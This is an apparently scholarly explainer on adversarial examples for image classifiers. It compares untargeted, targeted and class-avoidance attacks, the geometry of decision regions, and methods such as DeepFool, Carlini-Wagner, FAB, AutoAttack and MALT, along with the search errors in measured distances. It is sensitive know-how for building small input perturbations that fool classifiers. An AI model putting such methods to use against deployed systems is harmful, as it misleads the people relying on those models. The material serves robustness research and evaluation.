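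The untargeted goal requires the source to lose to at least one rival. Making it lose to every rival would be much harder. One slide in *Min-Distance Attacks* states this stricter condition, apparently through a misprint, because it takes a minimum over the rivals where the untargeted goal needs a maximum. In our example, all three rivals at least tie with S only when $x_1 \ge 2$ and $x_2 \ge 2.5$, which requires a change of about 3.2 instead of 1.

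The same formula applies under other norms, with a different length in the denominator. Chan derives the L∞ case, where every value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The attacker can shift each value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the margin. The total reduction is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weight differences, so that sum is the denominator.

The nearest class can change with the norm. Suppose we add a fifth class V with the score $x_1 + x_2 - 1.6$. Its margin at the origin is 1.6. Its weight difference has L2 length $\sqrt{2}$, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 2, so V is at distance $1.6/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$ in L2 and $1.6/2 = 0.8$ in L∞. P is at distance 1 in both, so the untargeted attacker would go to P under L2 and to V under L∞.

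When the distance is instead the sum of all absolute changes (the L1 norm), the denominator is the largest single weight difference, so the shortest way to the boundary is to put the whole change into one value. Xiao and colleagues prove that, as long as the limits on input values don't restrict the change, at least one wrong class has a nearest point that differs from the original in a single feature.

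### Classes that no input can reach

If we replace V with a class U whose score is $0.5x_1 - 1$, U scores −1 at the origin, tied with P for second place, and its pairwise boundary with S is at distance 1 / 0.5 = 2. But U is never the top class, because its score is at least as high as S's only when $x_1 \ge 2$, and at least as high as P's only when $x_1 \le 0$. U's score is always the average of S's and P's scores, minus 0.5, so it is always below the higher of the two.

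No change makes the classifier output U, so the distance to U is infinite. The identity still holds if we take the minimum of an empty set to be infinite. The untargeted distance stays at 1, and so does any avoidance distance for which P is an acceptable output. But the average over random targets becomes infinite, which is a reason to report medians or count failures separately.

*Stolen Probability (2020)* proves a general version of this for language models, where each possible next token is a class. If a class's weight vector lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains the other classes' weight vectors, some other class always scores at least as high. The result assumes that scores have no constant terms, and adding them can change the outcome. If U's score were $0.5x_1 - 0.4$, U would have the highest score for $x_1$ between 0.8 and 1.2 (with $x_2 = 0$). U would then be the nearest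 class, and the distance to P would increase from 1 to 1.2.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, include the constants and test directly whether any point satisfies all the inequalities that would give a class the highest score. They checked 7 language models and 143 translation models and found unreachable tokens in 13, all of them translation models. The tokens were mostly rare or garbled.

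With $K$ classes, $K-1$ features in the final layer are generally enough to make every ranking possible, so a ten-class image network with nine or more features generally avoids the problem. With fewer than $K-1$, some classes may be unreachable. Our example has five classes and two features, and a translation model may have 30,000 tokens and about 1,000 features. Such a layer can still reach every class. *Lost in Backpropagation (2026)* notes that two features are enough for a model to put the most likely token first. For instance, if all the weight vectors lie on a circle, none is inside the shape formed by the others.

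Limits on valid inputs can also make a class unreachable. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ had to stay between 0 and 2, the attacker could still reach P, but not Q, R or U. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the margin formula is again only a lower bound, because the nearest point on a boundary may not be a valid image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) computes the nearest valid point on a flat boundary exactly, in about the time it takes to sort the pixel values.

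### One region is convex, several together usually aren't

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In a linear classifier, the region of a class $t$ consists of the points where $t$ scores higher than every other class. Each of these $K-1$ conditions limits the region to one side of a flat boundary, and any set defined by such conditions is convex. Xiao and colleagues prove this, and also show that the point in a target's region nearest to the input lies on the region's surface.

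The acceptable set for the untargeted goal is a union of such regions. In our example, the untargeted attacker succeeds at (1.5, 0), which is in P, and at (0, 3), which is in R, but fails at their midpoint, (0.75, 1.5), which is in S. Likewise, an attacker avoiding P succeeds at (3.5, 0), which is in Q, and at (0, 3), but fails at their midpoint, (1.75, 1.5), which is in P.

Some unions do happen to be convex. Without R, the regions of P and Q would together fill the half-plane $x_1 \ge 1$.

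Convexity helps a search because, in a convex set, if no small step along the surface brings the attacker closer to the original, no large step will either. The untargeted set in our example is not convex, and it has two points where no small step helps, (1, 0) and (0, 2.5). A search that starts near R could stop at (0, 2.5), a change of 2.5, although a change of 1 is enough.

For linear classifiers, the untargeted distance is easier to compute than the targeted one, although Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, concludes that targeted attacks are easier to analyse. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, split the untargeted problem into $K-1$ small ones, each with a single condition (rival $j$ beats the source), and take the smallest distance. Without limits on the inputs, the margin formula gives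 each of these distances. The targeted distance requires solving one problem with $K-1$ conditions that must all hold at once. Under L2 this is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that software solves reliably but that has no such simple formula.

Class avoidance falls between untargeted and targeted attacks. The attacker needs some acceptable class to score higher than every avoided class, even if another acceptable class scores higher still. This gives $K - |A|$ problems, one for each acceptable class, and each problem has $|A|$ conditions, one for each avoided class. With ten classes and four of them avoided (including the source), the attacker solves six problems with four conditions each. Setting $|A| = 1$ gives the untargeted counts, and $|A| = K-1$ gives the targeted ones.

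Convexity also affects what happens when an attacker goes too far. Chan notes that a change that overshoots the boundary may stay in the intended class, return to the original class or end up in a third one. In a linear classifier it can't return, because a straight line that leaves a convex region never re-enters it. An untargeted attacker can therefore overshoot safely, but an attacker who must avoid Q may end up in it. Moving right from the origin, this second attacker succeeds from $x_1 = 1$, where P begins, but fails after $x_1 = 3$, where Q begins.

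### DeepFool: the linear calculation on a curved network

A neural network's boundaries are curved, so the margin formula doesn't apply to it directly. The identity and the ordering still hold, as they do for any classifier, but the distances are harder to find.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as if it were linear near the current input, do the linear calculation, move, and start again. For an untargeted attack under L2, each round works as follows:

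1. At the current point, compute every logit and its gradient. The gradients take the place of the weights $w_i$.
2. For each rival, divide the source's margin by the length of the difference between the two gradients. This estimates the distance to each pairwise boundary.
3. Choose the rival with the smallest estimate and move straight to its estimated boundary.
4. Stop if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

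The algorithm adds up all the steps and enlarges the total by 2% to push the input past the boundary. On a linear classifier, one round gives the exact answer. On the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, the algorithm usually needed fewer than three rounds. They point out that the algorithm is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

A small example shows how it can miss. Suppose there are two classes and the source's margin is

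$$g(x) = 1 - x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 - x_1x_2.$$

At the origin the margin is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves to (1, 0). The boundary curves away from this point, so the margin there is still 0.5. The gradient is now (0, −1), so the next step goes to (1, 0.5), where the margin is 0. The total change has length $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, but the nearest boundary point is at about (0.78, 0.67), 1.03 from the origin.

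Each step DeepFool took was the shortest path from its current point to the estimated boundary, but the steps together were not the shortest path from the original image. Croce and Hein identify the algorithm's main weakness as the lack of anything pulling it back towards the starting image, and their own method adds such a pull.

The true minimal change meets the boundary at a right angle, so a change can be tested by comparing its direction with the perpendicular to the boundary. In the small example, the change runs along (1, 0.5) and the perpendicular along (0.5, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, whereas the minimal change would give 1. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, ran this test on DeepFool's changes for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small, simple network, but only 0.14 and 0.21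 for two much deeper ones. They also found that DeepFool's changes often still worked after being shrunk by several per cent, so the algorithm was overshooting the boundary as well as approaching it at the wrong angle.

They add a correction after DeepFool reaches the boundary. The algorithm keeps only the part of the change that is perpendicular to the boundary there, then lets DeepFool continue from the corrected point. In our example, this shortens the change from 1.12 to 1.08 in one round. The improvement was far larger on real networks, where the median L2 distance fell from 0.26 to 0.09 on a CIFAR-10 network and from 0.31 to 0.09 on an ImageNet network. DeepFool's distances were about three times too large. An error of that size could make an untargeted distance appear larger than a targeted one if a better search produced the targeted one.

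The linear calculation can be exact for networks that use ReLU units, a common type that passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is exactly linear. The input space therefore splits into pieces with flat sides, and the attacker can solve the linear problem exactly within each piece by adding its sides as extra conditions. Croce and colleagues point out that doing this for every piece and taking the smallest answer would give the true minimal distance. There are far too many pieces for that, so their attack samples a few hundred.

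DeepFool needs more care with the other two goals because each of its steps aims at a boundary between the source class and one other class. In *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) adapt it to a chosen target by stepping only toward the boundary between source and target until the model predicts the target. They report that an earlier targeted version could get stuck at an intermediate point.

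The four-class example shows how their rule could also get stuck. An attacker aiming for Q moves to (2, 0), where Q ties with S but P wins. The margin between S and Q is now zero, so the next step has length zero. A tiny overshoot would get the attacker moving again, since the formula uses the absolute value of the margin and each further step doubles the distance past the S–Q boundary. But the attacker would then stop at an x-coordinate between 3 and 4 instead of at 3. Comparing Q with P, the current winner, gives a step of exactly 1 and reaches Q at (3, 0).

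The same shortcut can mislead an attacker who wants to avoid P. Of the two acceptable classes, Q has the nearer boundary with S (2 against 2.5), so an attacker who compares only these boundaries moves the input towards Q. Crossing that boundary puts the input in P, and the attacker has to continue to a distance of 3. Moving towards R would have taken only 2.5.

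## How the distances are estimated in neural networks

In the four-class example, we know that an attacker who avoids P by heading for Q moves the input farther than necessary, because R is only 2.5 away. For a large neural network, nobody knows the minimal distance, so we can't check an attack this way. Finding the exact minimal distance is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Croce and Hein explain that a standard solver can find the exact answer for some types of network, but that this requires too much computation for large, normally trained ones.

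Researchers therefore use successful attacks to find upper bounds on the distance and certificates, which are proofs that no change below a certain size works, to find lower bounds. Carlini and Wagner consider proofs sound but much harder to produce, and they warn that a weak attack may give an upper bound too high to be useful.

The two bounds are sometimes close. One network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has been proven to classify at least 93.32% of test digits correctly under any perturbation with an L∞ norm of at most 0.3. Croce and Hein (2020) reduced its accuracy to 93.96% with the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Its true accuracy under the worst-case perturbations therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

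### A lower bound from the margin

The simplest certificate needs two numbers for each rival class $j$: the source's margin over it, $g_j(x) = Z_s(x) - Z_j(x)$, and a limit $L_j$ on how fast that margin can change per unit of distance. After a change $\delta$, the margin is at least

$$g_j(x+\delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|.$$

While the margin is positive, the source outscores $j$, so $j$ can't be the answer. Every change that reaches $j$'s region must therefore have a size of at least $g_j(x)/L_j$. The distance to an acceptable set is the smallest of the distances to its members, so

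$$d_T(x) \ge \min_{j \in T} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

For a linear classifier, $L_j$ is the length of the weight difference, and each term is the distance to a pairwise boundary. For a nonlinear network, $L_j$ must be at least as large as the margin's steepest slope anywhere within the certified distance of the original input, not just at the input itself. Under L2, the slope is the Euclidean length of the margin's gradient. Under L∞, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

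The curved margin on which DeepFool went wrong shows the difference. At the origin both the margin and its slope are 1, so dividing one by the other gives a distance of 1, but this is only an estimate because the margin is steeper elsewhere. Within 0.55 of the origin the slope reaches about 1.82, and 1/1.82 is about 0.55, so 0.55 is the largest distance this method can certify. The true distance is 1.03, and DeepFool's answer was 1.12. Someone with only the certificate and the attack would know that the distance is between 0.55 and 1.12.

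Class $j$ must outscore every other class, not only the source, so we can improve the bound for a single class by computing the same ratio for each of the others and keeping the largest. For Q in the four-class example, the comparison with S gives 4/2 = 2. P leads Q by 3 at the origin and Q gains on P at a rate of 1, so the comparison with P gives 3/1 = 3, which is the true distance.

A good $L_j$ is hard to find for a deep network. The method that needs the least computation multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. The product is usually far larger than the network's steepest actual slope, so the certified distance is very small.

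### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Upper bounds come from searching for a small change that works. The condition $C(x+\delta) = t$ is awkward for a search because it is either true or false and gives no hint of which direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function $f$ that is zero exactly when the target has caught up with every other class, and positive otherwise:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big).$$

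They then look for the $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta).$$

The first term keeps the change small, the second moves the input towards the target, and the weight $c$ balances them. In the four-class example, an attacker aiming for P moves right along $x_1$ and minimizes $x_1^2 + c(1 - x_1)$ until reaching the boundary at $x_1 = 1$. If $c$ is below 2, the minimum is at $x_1 = c/2$, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. At $c = 2$, the attacker just reaches the boundary. By the same calculation, $c$ must be at least 5 for R and 6 for Q. With $c$ fixed at 3, the attacker would reach P but stop at 1.5 on the way to R or Q, and a tester might wrongly conclude that those classes could not be reached.

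For this reason Carlini and Wagner search for the weight $c$ separately in each attack, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure, for 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each. Too large a weight is also harmful on a curved network, because the search then follows the direction that reduces $f$ fastest, regardless of the size of the change. On MNIST, attacks rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1, while weights above 1 always worked but produced larger changes. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful weight gave a change within 5% of the smallest change found with any weight, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

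To keep the result a valid image, the attack writes each pixel value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$. It then rounds every value to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. The attack repeats the search from several random points near the original, since a single search can get stuck in a local minimum.

The choice of $f$ mattered more than the method of keeping pixels valid. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions and found a factor of three difference in quality between the best and the worst. The best was the margin between logits, and the worst was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which most earlier work had used. A probability near zero barely changes when the input changes slightly. For one of the probability-based versions, the average slope was about $2^{-20}$ at the original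 image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search at the original image is therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example. The target's logit rises almost linearly between the two images, so a single weight can work throughout the search.

### One loss for all three goals

Carlini and Wagner wrote $f$ for a single target. For any acceptable set $T$, the attacker can reverse the sign of the margin $m_T$ defined earlier and cut it off at zero:

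$$f_T(x') = \max\big(0,\; -m_T(x')\big).$$

The loss is the lead that the highest-scoring avoided class still has over the highest-scoring acceptable one. The altered tank already meets the untargeted goal, so its loss for that goal is 0. Its loss is 0.5 for avoiding the three military classes and 2.7 for reaching the target class, bus.

At any moment the slope of this loss depends on just two logits, the highest outside $T$ and the highest inside it. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, object that working on two logits at a time ignores what the change does to all the others. An attacker who pulls the altered tank towards lorry may raise self-propelled gun at the same time, and the loss takes no account of this until that class comes out on top. (Some losses act on every class in a group at once.)

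If $T$ has several members, the search also has to choose between them. The loss always favours the member that currently has the highest logit, which isn't necessarily the nearest, as Q and R showed.

### Why aiming at one class can give a shorter untargeted change

In practice, an untargeted search often does worse than a targeted one, even though it has more ways to succeed and should do at least as well. In a footnote, Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

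Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why with an example that has one input value and three classes. Here is a version with numbers filled in. The attacker may move $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and the two rivals trail the source by

$$Z_1 - Z_0 = -1 + 0.5x, \qquad Z_2 - Z_0 = -1 - 1.2x.$$

Class 1 never overtakes the source class and is still 0.5 behind at $x = 1$, where it comes closest. Class 2 overtakes the source near the left end and leads by 0.2 at $x = -1$. An untargeted search moves $x$ to increase the larger of the two expressions. To the right of zero, the larger one is class 1's, so a search that starts there moves right and gets stuck at $x = 1$, while a search that starts to the left of zero succeeds. The search therefore succeeds half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two.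 An attacker who targets class 1 once and class 2 once succeeds from any starting points.

The larger of two lines, one rising and one falling, has a valley in the middle and a peak at each end. The search climbs whichever side it starts on, so it can end at the lower peak. Each line alone has only one peak, so for a linear classifier, splitting the untargeted problem into one problem per rival, as in the previous section, prevents this. Gowal and colleagues prove that the split search always finds the best attack if the set of allowed changes is convex, the classifier is linear within that set, and the attacker makes one attempt per rival.

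In a million trials on random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes, the ordinary search, given two random starts, found a successful change in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one of the two rival classes was reachable, it succeeded in 92.39% of cases. More robust networks tend to have fewer reachable rivals, so the search is weakest on the networks that testers most want to measure accurately.

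Their attack, MultiTargeted, applies the split to neural networks. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a common method that takes many small steps to increase a loss and, after each step, moves the input back inside the budget if needed. In each run, MultiTargeted increases $Z_t - Z_s$ for one rival $t$, then moves on to the next rival. Any wrong answer counts as a success. Gowal and colleagues compared it with untargeted PGD that they had tuned for each network, giving both attacks the same number of steps. The table shows the remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

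| Network and L∞ budget | Tuned untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a method called TRADES, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images. The CIFAR-10 gains are small, but they are over an untargeted attack that already had 180 random starts of 1,000 steps each and had stopped benefiting from more starts. On MNIST the order reverses. Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear around each image, while this MNIST network was not. On a network like the MNIST one, even a search aimed at one class gets stuck, and many random starts help more than a better choice of loss.

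The choice of attack can also affect which of two networks looks stronger. On ImageNet, a network with noise-removing layers looked stronger than its standard counterpart under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

### The targeted parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the standard suite, builds on the same observation. Croce and Hein put four attacks into it, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

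- Untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring rivals in turn.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), aimed at the same nine.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's outputs.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD and FAB, giving the untargeted versions five random starts and the targeted versions nine target classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version reduced accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases for Auto-PGD and 29 of 32 for FAB. The difference for Auto-PGD was often one to three percentage points, but on one CIFAR-10 network accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. The untargeted search therefore missed a small enough change that existed for about an eighth of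 the test images. On MNIST the untargeted versions mostly did better, as Gowal and colleagues had also found. The comparison slightly favours the targeted versions because nine runs take more computing than five, but Gowal and colleagues had found that extra untargeted starts helped little.

The loss for the second attack is

$$-\frac{Z_s - Z_t}{Z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Z_{(3)} + Z_{(4)}\right)},$$

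where $Z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. The numerator is the same pair that MultiTargeted uses. The denominator ensures that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. Such a multiplication has no effect on the network's answers, but it can ruin a search based on cross-entropy, because with very large logits the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In the paper on FAB, Croce and Hein give a striking case of a CIFAR-10 network attacked at 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 90.2%. When they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, and with larger steps 2.5%. FAB, which isn't affected by the scale, left 0.3%.

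FAB estimates the minimal distance rather than testing a fixed budget, so one run gives the success rate at every budget. Like DeepFool, it begins each step by picking the rival class whose estimated boundary is nearest. It then finds the points on that boundary nearest the current input and nearest the original image, and moves to a mixture of the two. Once the network's answer has changed, FAB goes back a tenth of the way towards the original and continues looking for a smaller change. A short final search along the line to the original reduces the distance further.

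These refinements strongly affect the measured distances. Croce and Hein compared L2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using five limits on perturbation size for each. Average accuracy was 56.10% under DeepFool, 45.09% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 35.57% under FAB with 100 random starts (36.41% with ten). In the worst case, accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 65.4 percentage points higher than under the strongest attack.

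The targeted version of FAB was originally meant to reduce computation. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which means about 150 million partial derivatives for 1,000 classes and a 224 × 224 colour image. The targeted version considers only one rival class, so it needs only one gradient per step.

None of these targeted parts measures a targeted distance, because each tries to raise one rival class's score above the source class's but accepts any wrong answer as a success. In the four-class example, an attacker who raises Q's score relative to S's moves right and enters P at a distance of 1. AutoAttack would record a success at 1, although Q is 3 away.

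### Untargeted attacks reach few classes

An untargeted search that moves toward the highest-scoring wrong class should often end in the same few classes. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by running untargeted Auto-PGD at 8/255 on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks and counting the wrong answers. Averaged over the networks, about 225 of every 1,000 car images were misclassified, 135 of them as trucks. Of about 725 misclassified cat images, 243 were classified as dogs and 164 as frogs, but only 8 as cars. The pattern was largely symmetric, so trucks also tended to be misclassified as cars.

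This concentration could be geometric, since trucks may be the nearest class to cars. The search could also be overlooking other classes within reach. To find out, Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter, which adds random noise to the network's outputs at every step so that the search doesn't always move toward the same wrong class. Jitter reduced accuracy further than three standard losses did on all 19 networks. The improvement over the best of the three was 13.8 percentage points on one network, but the median was only about 0.5. The concentration is therefore probably mainly geometric on most of these networks.

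One network is a clear exception. An untargeted attack with the scale-free loss never turned any image into a car or a truck, while Jitter did. Accuracy was 51.29% under the scale-free loss and 47.85% under Jitter, or 50.19% and 43.62% with ten times as many steps. Croce and Hein seem to have tested the same network, and targeting nine classes in turn reduced its accuracy to 41.74%.

Jitter's changes were also much smaller, with an average L2 length of 0.19 compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other losses. Jitter shrinks the change once it has found a wrong answer, whereas the other losses don't penalize larger changes within the budget, so the difference in length doesn't mean that the overlooked classes were three times closer.

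### Choosing which classes to aim at

With ten classes, an attacker can target all nine rivals. With 1,000 classes this is too slow, so the attacker has to choose a few. AutoAttack chooses them by their logits alone. MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, takes the 100 rivals with the highest logits and ranks them by margin divided by speed. It then runs Auto-PGD on the best nine. DeepFool computes the same ratio at every step, but MALT computes it only once, at the original image. MALT's ranking can therefore stay useful over the whole path only if the network is nearly linear over that distance. Melamed and colleagues found that the logits closely followed a straight-line prediction as images were moved towards adversarial examples, although less closely for images that were hard to attack.

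On four CIFAR-100 networks and five ImageNet networks, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on a few more for eight of the nine networks. The largest difference was 0.07 percentage points. On the strongest ImageNet network, accuracy was 59.90% under AutoAttack and 59.84% under MALT, a difference of three images out of 5,000. MALT's main benefit was speed, and it ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and three to four times faster on CIFAR-100. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 did not change the result.

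These results suggest that AutoAttack's shortlist rarely misses a reachable class, at least at these budgets. How well the attack searched towards each class mattered more. When Melamed and colleagues kept MALT's ranking but replaced Auto-PGD with FAB, the same ImageNet network's accuracy under attack was 60.64%, so FAB failed on about 40 images for which Auto-PGD could find adversarial examples.

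*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the de facto gold standard, and cites a newer method that gets comparable untargeted results in 100 steps, compared with AutoAttack's 4,900. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack at several L∞ budgets on 1,024 images. DAWA is designed to break defences that add dummy classes to a network to catch attacked inputs. An attack that only pushes an input away from its source class can move it into a dummy class without causing a real error. In the terms used here, the dummy class belongs in the avoided set, and an ordinary untargeted loss has the wrong objective.

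### Small changes towards a chosen class

The attacks from MultiTargeted to MALT all look for any wrong answer. An attacker who needs one particular class has to satisfy all $K-1$ conditions at once, and JMA, the attack by Tondi and colleagues, handles them together. It treats the network as linear around the current image, so that a change $\delta$ moves the list of logits by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of every logit's slope with respect to every input value. The attack then works in two stages:

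1. For any desired movement $v$ of the logits, the smallest change that produces it is $\delta = J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}v$, and its squared length is $v^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}v$.
2. Among all movements that put the target on top, JMA finds the one for which this length is smallest. As in the linear case, this is a quadratic programme.

The second stage accounts for some combinations of logits being easier to change than others. The smallest input change that reaches the target's region may change the logits a lot. On a linear classifier, one round gives the exact targeted distance, as long as the limits on pixel values don't interfere.

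A real network is nonlinear, so the calculated change may miss the target. If it does, JMA takes a small step in the calculated direction and recalculates. Once it reaches the target, JMA searches back along the line to the original image for a smaller change that still reaches it.

Tondi and colleagues call the results nearly optimal, but the proof of optimality covers only the linear version of the problem. They compared JMA with Carlini and Wagner's attack on a network that recognises German traffic signs, using 200 correctly classified images and a random target for each. JMA reached the target more often and in far fewer steps, taking about 2.5 seconds per image at its best setting, but its changes were larger on average. They attribute this to the fact that JMA tends to change all the logits, when raising the target's logit is usually enough on such a network. Another possible reason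 is that the averages cover only successful attacks, and the additional images on which JMA succeeded may have been harder. JMA's advantage was much clearer on networks that represent each class by a codeword spread over many outputs. On a CIFAR-10 network of this kind, JMA succeeded on every image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 49%.

### What a measured gap is made of

Every measured distance is the true distance plus a search error that can't be negative. If $e$ stands for this error, then

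$$\text{measured gap} = (d_{\text{targeted}} - d_{\text{untargeted}}) + (e_{\text{targeted}} - e_{\text{untargeted}}).$$

The measured gap between the targeted and untargeted distances is the true gap, which depends only on the network and the image, plus the difference between the two searches' overshoots, which can be positive or negative. For example, if an image's true distances are 1.0 untargeted and 1.5 targeted, the true gap is 0.5. If the untargeted search overshoots by 0.3 and the targeted search by 0.1, the measured gap is 0.3. If the overshoots are swapped, it is 0.7.

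Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same method for both goals in their comparison. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee equal errors. For example, MultiTargeted and ordinary PGD take the same kind of steps but find different numbers of adversarial examples because they follow different losses.

An experimenter can avoid the weakness of the untargeted loss by targeting every wrong class in turn and taking the smallest result as the untargeted distance. This also guarantees that the measured distances are in the right order. Carlini and Wagner obtained their best-case figures this way. But the smallest of several measurements also tends to be one with a small error. Suppose all nine wrong classes are at a distance of exactly 1, and each search overshoots by a random amount between 0 and 0.4. The average measured distance is 1.2, while the smallest of the nine is about 1.04 on average.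 The experimenter would report a gap of 0.16 between a random target and the easiest one, although the true gap is zero. More random starts for every target would reduce both the errors and this false gap.

A certificate can prove a minimum gap between the targeted and untargeted distances. If it proves that no change below 0.8 reaches the target, and an untargeted attack has succeeded with a change of 0.5, then the true gap is at least 0.3, however poor the search was. A targeted and an untargeted attack alone can't establish this, because a better search might still find a targeted change of 0.5.

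## How much farther a chosen class is in practice

The best-known measurements of this gap come from Carlini and Wagner, who in 2016 attacked 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They averaged the distance to the easiest wrong class, to a random one and to the hardest. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked all nine wrong classes of every image. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so they sampled 100. Their ImageNet table labels the easiest and hardest columns "untargeted" and "least likely", although the text describes them as the easiest and hardest of the 100 sampled classes. Every attack reached its target, so the averages leave out no failures.

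| Dataset and norm | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class | Random ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
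| ImageNet, L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 | 108 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The ratios run from 1.2 to 108, so no single figure describes how much farther a chosen class is. A large ratio can still mean a small change. On ImageNet, the hardest of 100 classes was seven times as far away as the easiest, yet the change needed to reach it was too small for a person to see. Its L2 length was 2.22. Spread over the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 pixel picture, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.0043 per value, or roughly one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

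### Zeros and weak searches

The CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about 200 of the 1,000 best-case distances are zero. If the other 800 account for the whole average of 0.17, they average 0.17 / 0.8 ≈ 0.21.

In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) ran the same attack on correctly classified images only and got 0.209. They got 0.392 for a random class and 0.546 for the hardest class, which are 1.9 and 2.6 times as large. The zeros had inflated the ratio for the hardest class to 3.0 in the original result but hardly changed the ratio for a random class. Carlini and Wagner had already left out misclassified images on ImageNet, and their MNIST network was 99.5% accurate, so neither result has this problem.

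A weak search can distort the gap much more. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, an attack that shrinks its L2 budget by 5% after every success and enlarges it by 5% after every failure. On ImageNet, the paper reports an average distance of 0.84 to a random class and 1.22 to the hardest of 100, compared with 0.96 and 2.22 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The two tests used different images and sampled classes, but both used the Inception v3 architecture, and a drop from 2.22 to 1.22 is too large to attribute to sampling. Nearly half of the old worst-case distance was probably search error. DDN's untargeted distance was 0.36, no better than Carlini and Wagner's 0.32. With the smallest available distance for each goal, the ratios of targeted to untargeted distance on ImageNet fall from 3.0 (random class) and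 6.9 (hardest class) to about 2.6 and 3.8.

Search error can also hide or reverse the gap. Carlini and Wagner ran DeepFool, an untargeted attack, on the same networks. Its average distance on ImageNet was 0.91, almost the same as the 0.96 their own attack needed for a random target. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.85, well above the 0.51 their attack needed for the hardest class.

### Why the gap depends on the norm

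The margin formula for linear classifiers applies under both L2 and L∞, but each norm measures how fast the margin shrinks differently. If two rival classes have similarly shaped slopes and one trails by twice as much as the other, it is twice as far away in both norms. The ratios should therefore be similar under the two norms, and on MNIST they are 1.3 and 1.9 under L2 and 1.2 and 1.8 under L∞.

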